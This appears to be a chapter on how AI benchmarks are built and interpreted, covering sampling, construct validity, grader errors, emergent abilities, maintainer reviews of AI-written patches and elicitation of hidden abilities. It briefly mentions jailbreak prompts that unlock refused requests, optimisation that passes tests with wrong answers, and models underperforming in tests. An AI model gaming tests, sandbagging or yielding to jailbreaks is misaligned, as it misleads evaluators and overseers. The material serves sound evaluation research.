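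Convenience samples are easy to collect, and questions from human exams come with answers that have already been checked. But the exam's designers chose the questions for their own purposes. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with larger numbers, where, according to Bean and colleagues, language models struggle. A model might find the right method for a hard counting problem and still fail if the last step were to multiply two seven-digit numbers. Recent models may be much better at this, but AIME scores can't show whether they are.

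Adding more past papers would not help, because they were all written for contestants who couldn't use calculators. The tester could replace the numbers with larger ones and recompute the answers, though many contest problems have a neat solution only because of their particular numbers. The tester could also let the model use a calculator, but then the claim must be about the model with a calculator. The simplest fix is to narrow the claim to problems with easy arithmetic.

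### Construct validity

Even a perfect random sample does not help if the domain is wrong, as when a tester uses AIME problems to measure intelligence. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also treats a model's capability as a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, we cannot measure directly. Tests of "mathematical reasoning" need evidence of construct validity, but tests of two-digit addition hardly do, since the domain and correct outputs are explicit. Researchers have several ways to check construct validity.

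A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of its subject. GSM8K has face validity as a test of mathematical reasoning because solving word problems plainly involves some of it. Face validity is a weak requirement, since a test can meet it while leaving out most of the subject.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent all the important parts of its subject. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured something close to this for benchmarks of AI agents by matching their items to 23 fields in which Americans work. GDPval's 220 items covered 11 of the fields (47.8%). WebShop has 12,251 items, all shopping tasks on a mock website, and a sample of 300 covered 2 fields (8.7%). Adding items makes a benchmark's average score more precise but doesn't necessarily make the benchmark cover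 more of its subject.

Research on cognitive abilities is similarly concentrated. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divided capabilities into 14 domains and 91 subskills and matched 15,934 papers on language models to them. In 10 of the 14 domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the papers. A paper can cover several subskills, so the others may also be represented, but benchmark builders who follow the literature are likely to start from the same subskill.

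Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with those of tests of different things. For example, two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with the ranking from a test of social bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both properties on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on all of them, grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

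The safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check because tests with the same stated subject ranked the models quite differently. The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, since tests of reasoning often agreed with tests of knowledge as closely as with each other. Sometimes benchmarks with the same answer format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, matched those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. This accuracy score is often the only bias score that developers report for a commercial model, so an improvement in it may only reflect better reasoning.

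These correlations are hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues point out that two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one is bad or because they define reasoning in different but defensible ways. Scores for reasoning and recall may also rise together, even though they measure different things, because training larger models on more data can improve both. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) holds that reasoning scores should be uncorrelated with scores for something theoretically distinct, such as social intelligence. That seems too strict for models whose abilities mostly improve together. Desai and colleagues require only that tests of different things correlate less strongly than tests of the same thing.

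Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance the tester has not yet seen. A hospital could check it by scoring several models on medical exam questions and then counting the errors each makes in drafting patient notes over the following months. If the models ranked differently on the exam and the notes, the exam would be a poor basis for choosing a model, however well it covered medicine.

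Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the setting in which people would use the model. Bean and colleagues classify writing a database query from a user's request as a complete real-world task, and answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe as a constructed one. Real tasks mix several abilities, so a constructed task may be useful for isolating one, but someone then has to show that that ability matters outside the test.

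### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues used these ideas to assess how researchers build benchmarks in practice. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced these to 522 by screening titles and abstracts. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining articles and kept 445. People also classified 50 of the 2,189 articles by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine they judged relevant and two they judged irrelevant. This is encouraging, but nine relevant articles are too few to show how many the model missed overall.

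One expert coded each article by answering a long list of questions about it. A second converted the answers to standard categories, and the first checked the result. For a random 46 articles, two experts coded the same article independently. They gave matching answers 68.1% of the time on average. Some matches happen by luck, so Bean and colleagues also report a corrected measure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

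$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of matching answers and $k$ is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is what random guessing would produce. On the yes-or-no question of whether an article defines what its benchmark measures, the experts agreed 53.7% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.073. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, but several of the review's most quoted findings come from questions with much lower agreement.

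| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| The definition is contested (among those that give one) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
| At least some items come from convenience sampling | 27.0% or 39.3% | 0.122 |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | 0.146 |
| The article offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |

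Two of the shares are also unclear in the review itself. In its results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" used it in part, a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The text gives the share of contested definitions as 47.8%, but the counts in the appendix (225 contested and 203 widely agreed) give 52.6%. The review therefore supports rough statements, such as that about half of the definitions were contested, better than comparisons of a few percentage points. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and anything after 2024.

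The experts classed 55.2% of the benchmarks as using targeted sampling at least in part and only 17.1% as using random sampling. For most of these benchmarks, then, the sampling procedure does not justify extending the average score to a wider domain. There is even less evidence on realism. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but according to the appendix, most of these articles (119) had benchmarks that the experts already considered realistic. Only 23 compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, which would test predictive validity.

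### Mapping benchmarks onto American jobs

Developers often claim that a model can do economically valuable work, but this domain is so large that most test sets sample only a small part of it. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks that people in them perform. In October 2026, the company Mercor matched 29 benchmarks to these tasks and published the result as *A benchmark map of the US economy*. A language model read each benchmark item and tagged it with every O*NET task it seemed to match. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it.

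By that rule, the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of the 923 occupations had at least one covered task. These included 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 job families had no covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage, although this figure also depends on a language model's estimates of how long each task takes. Existing benchmarks test many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of legal secretaries', even though the two occupations are similarly exposed to AI.

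The figure of 208 occupations is generous in one respect, because an occupation needs only one covered task to count. O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, for example, and the occupation would count the same whether benchmarks covered one of them or all 22. The map understates coverage in other respects, because Mercor included only 29 benchmarks, limited the number per job family, and left out those on which leading models already score near the top. Some tasks that models do well may therefore appear as gaps. Mercor describes the results as provisional and says it cannot easily tell how much the short list of benchmarks lowers the estimates.

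Mercor also has a commercial interest in publicising these gaps. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it supplies AI developers and other companies with training data and evaluations. But academic research supports the general pattern. Wang and colleagues, whose matching method Mercor adapted, studied 43 benchmarks and found that they concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They classed 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. They suggest that benchmark builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and answers are easy to check.

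Both maps depend on the official lists of tasks, which are incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and identified 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. A benchmark could cover every official task in those occupations and still leave out part of what the workers do.

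## Grading the answers

After a tester chooses the items, a grader decides which answers succeed. Grading two-digit addition only requires comparing each answer with the correct sum, but even competent reviewers may disagree about whether a change to a large program succeeds. A grader's mistakes distort the score, and even an error-free grader can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

### From answer keys to human judges

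Exact match is the cheapest way to grade, because once the answer key is written, checking another model's answers costs almost nothing. Bean and colleagues found that 40.7% of the benchmarks in their review used only exact match. As with GSM8K, it can reject correct answers in an unexpected form. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a structured format such as JSON, which is itself difficult for some models. Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately and letting models retry. Exact match also accepts lucky guesses, so a model that picks at random among four options will score about 25%.

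A program can grade answers that nobody wrote down beforehand. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems that users and developers reported in open-source software. According to the research group Epoch AI, a model gets the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader then runs tests on the patched code. Tests that failed before the fix should now pass, and tests that passed before it should still pass.

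Such tests run quickly and work for any number of models, but they check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a patch can pass them all and still contain a bug. They can also reject a correct patch, for example if they look for an exact error message or function name (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

Some qualities, such as the clarity of an explanation, are hard to check with an answer key or a program. Testers often write a rubric, or list of criteria, for these qualities and have a language model apply it. Bean and colleagues found model judges in 17.1% of benchmarks, though only 3.1% relied on them alone. A model judge is much cheaper than a person, but it may miss errors that it would make itself, or give longer answers higher grades. Testers therefore need to compare a sample of its grades with those given by people.

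Human ratings appeared in 13.0% of the benchmarks and were the only grading method in 1.8%. Collecting them is slow and expensive, and has to be repeated for every new model. Raters also disagree with each other, so their verdicts contain errors too.

### Sound tests and complete tests

Sunehag calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Passing a sound test proves success, and failing a complete test proves failure. Suppose the task is to write a function that works on every input, and the test checks it on a hundred inputs. Every correct function passes, so the test is complete. But a program that stores the hundred correct answers and returns a wrong answer for every other input also passes, so the test is not sound.

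Both properties depend on the goal. The GSM8K grader is sound if the goal is to get the right number, but not if the goal is to write a valid solution.

Let $p$ be the share of answers that are really right, $\alpha$ the share of wrong answers that pass and $\beta$ the share of right answers that fail. Then

$$\text{score}=p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$$

The table applies this to two invented models that each answer 100 questions. The weak model gets 20 right and the strong one gets 90.

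| Grader | Weak model's score | Strong model's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Sound only (fails 10% of right answers) | 18 | 81 | 63 |
| Complete only (passes 30% of wrong answers) | 44 | 93 | 49 |
| Neither (makes both errors) | 42 | 84 | 42 |

False passes raise the weak model's score more, because it gives more wrong answers, and false fails lower the strong model's score more. With $\beta$ at 10%, even a perfect model would score only 90, so if scores on a benchmark stop rising, the grader may be the cause. The two errors can also cancel out. With the last grader, a model that is right 75% of the time scores exactly 75, so a plausible average is no evidence that the individual grades are correct.

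If people regrade a sample of answers, the tester can estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and solve the equation for $p$. For the weak model's score of 42, this gives (0.42 − 0.30)/0.60, or 20%. The correction works only if the error rates are the same for the model under test as for the sample, and they may not be, especially if developers have trained the model to pass this kind of test. Sunehag points out that when passing with a wrong answer takes less work than passing with a right one, optimising to pass with little work favours wrong answers.

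### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and exact match requires all ten to be correct. If a model gets each token right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $q^{10}$. As $q$ rises in equal steps from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the exact-match score goes from 0.001 to 0.01, 0.11 and 0.60. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that the model suddenly gained an ability at the last step.

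This arithmetic was central to a dispute over "emergent abilities". In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to be absent from smaller language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their criterion was that models given a few examples in the prompt perform no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Multi-step reasoning was among the abilities said to meet it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. When they replotted results with continuous metrics, such as the probability a model gives to the correct tokens, the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

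Later work confirmed that the metric can have this effect. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) considers items whose answers have $k$ parts that must all be right. If the error rate on each part falls in proportion to $1/\lambda^{r}$ as the scale $\lambda$ grows, exact match reaches a given level at about $k^{1/r}$ times the scale needed for a one-part item. With $r=1/2$, a ten-part item would need about 100 times the scale. In the paper's experiments on trained models, scores rose gradually on one-part items but jumped on items with several parts.

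But the metric does not explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found a turning point in pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On some tasks, performance improved only once the loss had fallen below a threshold, even when measured with continuous metrics. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* itself found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, lists further sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in internal representations during single training runs. According to the review, it is an open question which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. A sudden change during one model's training is also only indirect evidence about Wei and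 colleagues' original claim, which was based on comparing models of different sizes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends running several checks before claiming that an ability is emergent. These include using a continuous score, separating easy items from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them.

Exact match is still the better metric when a partly correct answer is useless. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number copied correctly has no use for nine correct digits, so for them an increase in exact-match accuracy from 11% to 60% is a large and real improvement. A continuous metric is more useful for forecasting, because it can show progress while exact-match accuracy is still close to zero.

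### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Software developers want patches they can use in their projects, and passing the tests is only part of that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025) by giving 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent could not see the tests, and it passed all of them on 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

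The researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged none of them ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not correctly do what the task required. These four patches were still useful, since METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed. Both projects have strict standards, and a smaller project might have accepted the same patches.

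In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the AI patches, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they were not told who or what had written any of the patches.

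The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the automatic scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' with this adjustment and about 35 points higher without it. Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that result is weak and was not statistically significant among models that had been the best at their release.

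Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed real bugs. Others worked, as the tests showed, but the project would not want them because they were badly written or ignored its conventions.

METR also checked whether the tests rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 problems, and METR found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. By the maintainers' standard, the tests therefore rejected few valid patches but accepted many invalid ones. The evidence for the first finding is limited, though, and OpenAI, which said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, reported that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

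METR's results show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that a model could resolve 60% of such problems to the maintainers' satisfaction. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults in the models' code.

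### Building acceptance into the grader

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to automate maintainers' judgment. For the first version, released in June 2026, maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and their grading criteria. According to Lu and colleagues, this took more than 40 hours per task, or over 6,000 in total. Once the tasks and criteria are written, software can grade any number of models.

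The grader runs ordinary tests to check whether the code works. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files the agent may change, and a language model judges style and design. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

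The task authors also test the grader for both kinds of error. They submit a deliberately wrong solution, and if it passes, the grader is not sound. They then submit a valid solution that differs from the reference, which should pass if the grader is complete. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as a lower rate of false positives and in another as fewer errors of both kinds.

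Blockers can be very strict. One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings longer than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but a later change to the function could have sent the first line to a different place from the rest. A maintainer could reasonably object, but the fix would be quick. The patch still gets a zero, the same score as a patch that does nothing.

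Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest of the models compared in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

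A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the model's patches cleared every blocker, because no patch can earn more than full credit. The share could be higher. If 70% of the patches cleared every blocker and earned 70% of the available credit on average, the score would be 49%. The score doesn't measure how many of those patches maintainers would actually accept. That depends on how well the criteria capture their judgment, and a blind review like METR's would be the natural way to find out.

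Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and develops its own models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted one of these models, SWE-2, with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9%, sixth of the eight models Cognition listed. Publishing the lower ranking suggests that Cognition was not only trying to flatter its own model. But it also benefits if customers believe that passing tests is not enough and that Cognition knows how to measure what tests miss. When it launched the benchmark, Cognition said it had no plans to release the tasks, in order to avoid contamination. Withholding them also makes it harder for outsiders to check the grading.

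## Choosing prompts, tools and effort

METR gave the models it tested one attempt at each coding problem, and some models might have produced acceptable patches if they could have revised their work. After choosing the test items and the grader, a tester therefore still has to choose the test conditions, which include the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on time and computing. Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do.

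The choice of prompt, tools and effort can change a score more than switching models does. Qwen1.5-7B's score on GSM8K rose sevenfold with a different prompt. Harding and Sharadin give other examples. Adding worked examples to the prompt improves results on many tasks, and changing the sampling procedure can too. Changing how text is split into tokens significantly improved language models' results on Chollet's grid puzzles. Jailbreak prompts get models to answer requests they normally refuse.

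### What belongs to the model

To test whether someone can spot forged Ming vases, an evaluator has to decide how bright the room is, how long the person may look at each vase and whether they may pick it up. The lighting is clearly not part of the person, but it is less obvious what counts as part of a language model. Harding and Sharadin propose treating a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed across all their tests of that model, and as a test condition if they vary it.

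| Feature | Do evaluators vary it? | Status under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | No | Part of the model |
| Tokenizer | Rarely | Test condition, but a borderline case |
| Prompt, worked examples, sampling rule | Yes | Test conditions |
| Tools, time, reasoning budget | Yes | Test conditions |
| Agent software always used with the model | No | Part of a larger system under test |
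| Further training | It changes the parameters | Produces a new model |

Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's parameters. This supports the last row, which may seem strict because developers often describe a fine-tuned model as a version of the old one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* separates an agent's language model from its harness, the code that writes prompts, calls tools and keeps records between steps. If a company sells the model and harness only as a unit, every test of the product uses the same harness, so customers can reasonably treat the whole product as the thing tested. A researcher can instead vary one and keep the other fixed, by running five models in one harness or one model in five harnesses.

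Under the rule, the boundary depends on what testers happen to do, so one laboratory could move it by varying something that everyone else had left alone. Harding and Sharadin accept this because they regard the boundary as largely a convention. Anyone claiming a capability therefore has to say which unit they mean. If a filter perfectly blocks one kind of harmful output, the product can't produce that output, but the model inside it still can. A developer deciding whether to release the model's parameters needs to know both facts.

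### Failures of competence and failures of performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, a system's underlying capacity, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Their standard example is a sentence such as "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died," which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. Most readers lose track, and the usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run short of working memory. Performance can also exceed competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast an anxious student, who fails a test despite knowing the material, with a cheat, who passes without knowing it.

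The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models have no gap between competence and performance. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote him as writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault" and that more time and resources would not help them. They take his reasoning to be that a model's parameters and the preceding text completely determine its probabilities for the next word, and that the model always computes these probabilities. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, which Katzir co-wrote, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025) likewise see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how models handle nested sentences or subject-verb agreement.

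Hu and Levy suggest that a model's competence could be the probabilities it gives to sentences, and its performance the answers it gives when asked about them. They tested six models, the most recent from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. For grammar, they used 735 pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They measured directly whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They also asked the model whether a sentence was good English, or which of the two was better.

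Across four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers to questions matched those probabilities less well as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction. A model could give the right sentence a higher probability and still answer a question about it wrongly, so a tester who only asked questions would underestimate the model. The study covered only three styles of question and gave the models no worked examples. It also left out chat models, because OpenAI did not provide the token probabilities required for direct measurement.

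Ziv and colleagues object to treating a model's probabilities as its knowledge of grammar. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely mistake, while the sentence about the mouse is correct but very unlikely. They compare probabilities in their own experiments, but call this an extremely lenient test. They find large-scale studies that ask models for grammatical judgments hard to interpret. The two sides disagree about what a model's competence is, but neither gives much weight to a model's wrong answer to "Is this sentence grammatical?"

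Comparisons with people can also be unfair when only the people are prepared for the task. In one study, people beat language models on subject–verb agreement in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. Millière and Rathkopf describe how another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, made up for this by putting a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The examples probably showed the models what the task was. The models may also have learned something about agreement from them, but a handful of sentences could hardly have taught them English agreement from nothing.

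### Tools and reasoning budgets

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence. One is a skill that the test requires but isn't meant to measure. They illustrate it with a dispute over letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles, but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar order, which the models did badly unless they could run Python code.

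The dispute is about whether counting is separate from analogical reasoning. People also have to keep track of how many places to move, though they can look back at the shuffled alphabet. If counting is only a means of writing down the answer, a test with Python measures analogical reasoning better than one without it. But if keeping track of positions is part of seeing the analogy, Python handles some of what the test was meant to measure. The tester has to decide between these views before choosing the tools, and the score doesn't show which is right.

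A model can also fail a task because it does too little computation before answering. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and theoretical work shows that it cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes. Developers now train reasoning models to benefit from this, and a tester can set how many tokens such a model may use for reasoning before it answers.

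Millière and Rathkopf report two 2025 results on how effort affects a model's answers, evidently added in a revision. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget raised scores on difficult mathematics and science benchmarks. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal calculation without writing anything. In one test, someone made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to fill in what it was. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

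In that example, the model received more computation but no hint, tool or worked example. Katzir's claim that extra resources don't help is therefore wrong for language models in general. It is true of a single pass with a fixed input, which gives the same probabilities every time. Whether a model "has more time" depends on whether we mean one pass or the whole process of producing an answer. Benchmarks usually measure the whole process.

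But extra reasoning does not remove every weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable. Reasoning models do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the answer is. The book also reports that in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, agents that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once their harness added explicit reasoning and checking steps. That improvement belongs to the system as a whole, and it might disappear if the same model ran in a simpler harness.

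The remaining obstacle is interference inside the network. Small transformers trained on modular addition can develop a general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Their scores on new sums improve only after further training removes the memorised answers, so a tester who sees only the models' outputs would probably conclude that the general method appeared when the scores improved.

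The risk with all these explanations is that someone who wants to defend a model can blame any failure on the conditions. To guard against this, evaluators can ask for conditions under which the model succeeds. Lampinen's prompts and the larger reasoning budgets are such conditions, but the mere possibility that a better prompt exists is not enough.

### Abilities left in place after training

Stronger evidence of hidden abilities comes from models whose abilities researchers knew in advance. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, the source of the strict definition of capability discussed earlier, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied how fine-tuning a model to do something else affects an ability it already has. They compiled a short program directly into the parameters of some transformers, so they knew what these could do. They trained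 others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar.

In the main experiment, Jain and colleagues took a model trained to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could succeed by counting *a* as before and adding 1. If it had rarely counted *b* in its original training, it seems to have learned roughly this method. It did well on strings that followed the pattern but poorly on others.

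The fine-tuned model still had its old ability to count *a*s. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (small adjustments at each step), removing just 5 to 15 neurons made the model good at counting *a*s again and worse at the new task. Linear readouts of the inner layers could also still recover the number of *a*s. Jain and colleagues call the thin added part a wrapper. The compiled models gave consistent results, although a larger learning rate changed the underlying calculation in some cases.

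They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. Models that had often counted *b* in their original training recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had rarely done so took about 3,000 steps, while a model that had to learn to count *a* after learning to count *b* took 4,500. The last two figures are fairly close, so for models that had rarely counted *b*, the speed of recovery is weaker evidence than the pruning.

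In a test closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned small story-writing models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. A control model had never seen twists in its original training.

| Steps of retraining | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% of stories have a twist | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
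| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The middle column shows one of six fine-tuned versions, chosen here because it started level with the control. All six were ahead of the control after 30 steps. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from very few stories.

Harding and Sharadin point out that this kind of retraining can serve as a test. If a little fine-tuning brings out an ability, the original model probably had it already, and the amount of computing required gives a rough measure of how hidden it was. The control column shows why the fine-tuning has to be brief. After 3,000 steps, the model with no earlier training on twists wrote them as often as the others, so success no longer showed what a model could do before retraining. Testers of large commercial models rarely have such a control.

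An ability can also exist before ordinary prompts bring it out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others never did. They also tried two methods on copies of the models saved earlier in training. One added a "blue" component to the model's internal activations, and the other asked for a more intense blue than normal. Both worked in every run from about 6,000 steps.

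Neither method worked before about 6,000 training steps, although the researchers were adding the same help, so something in the model must have changed at that point. This suggests that the methods did not supply the missing ability themselves. In another check, the researchers put the part of a fully trained model that processes prompts into copies from earlier in training, which then succeeded from about the same point. The remaining steps therefore seem to have taught the model mainly to connect prompts to an ability it already had.

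Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. Ordinary prompts never produced women with hats within 2 million steps, but changing the model's activations did. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic images. Their results and the counting experiments establish that hidden abilities occur, but not how common they are in large language models. Since a model may also refuse a task or underperform in a test, a low score is weaker evidence about its capability than a high one.

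### Comparing models fairly

Giving every model the same prompt seems fair, but it may suit one model and handicap another. Harding and Sharadin argue that a comparison of capabilities should find the best conditions for each model separately. They contrast this with HELM, an evaluation framework whose developers kept the prompts the same for all models because they regarded prompting as the user's behaviour. These approaches answer different questions. HELM's approach suits someone who wants to know what people will get from an ordinary prompt, and the other suits someone who wants to know what a model can do. A tester can report both results, using a procedure such as this:

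1. State which parts of the system are under test and which may vary. Rule out prompts that contain the answer.
2. Give each model equal effort: the same number of candidate prompts, the same staff time and the same computing budget for the search. The prompts themselves may differ.
3. Choose the best conditions on a separate development set.
4. Run the chosen conditions on the test set, along with the default settings and a plain prompt.
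5. Report both scores with the cost of each, counting reasoning tokens, tool calls and failed attempts.

Equal effort matters most when developers test their own models against rivals. They may have spent months learning to prompt their own model and only an afternoon on each rival, in which case the scores would partly reflect the difference in effort.

The development set prevents a subtler error, which is mistaking a lucky prompt for a better one. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, by luck. Running that prompt on fresh questions would bring the expected score back to 50%. Trying more prompts for one model than for another would also inflate its score more, which is another reason to keep the effort equal.

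Cost can reverse a ranking. The following figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 62% at $0.02 a problem | 70% at $0.05 a problem |
| Best found | 84% at $0.40 a problem | 78% at $0.10 a problem |

Model A has the higher best-found score, 84%, which is the relevant figure for a regulator worried about what a well-funded group could do with the model. A business that can spend at most 10 cents a problem would do better with Model B, unless it finds cheaper settings that bring out more of A's ability. A best-found score is only a lower limit on the best possible score, because someone could raise it with a better prompt or another tool without changing the model's parameters.

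## Estimating the score and its uncertainty

In the last example, Model A's best score was 84% and Model B's was 78%. If each had attempted only 50 problems, Model A's 6-point lead could easily have been luck, and another 50 problems might have reversed it. A tester who reports a score therefore also needs to estimate how far it may be from the quantity it is meant to measure.

### From a count to an error bar

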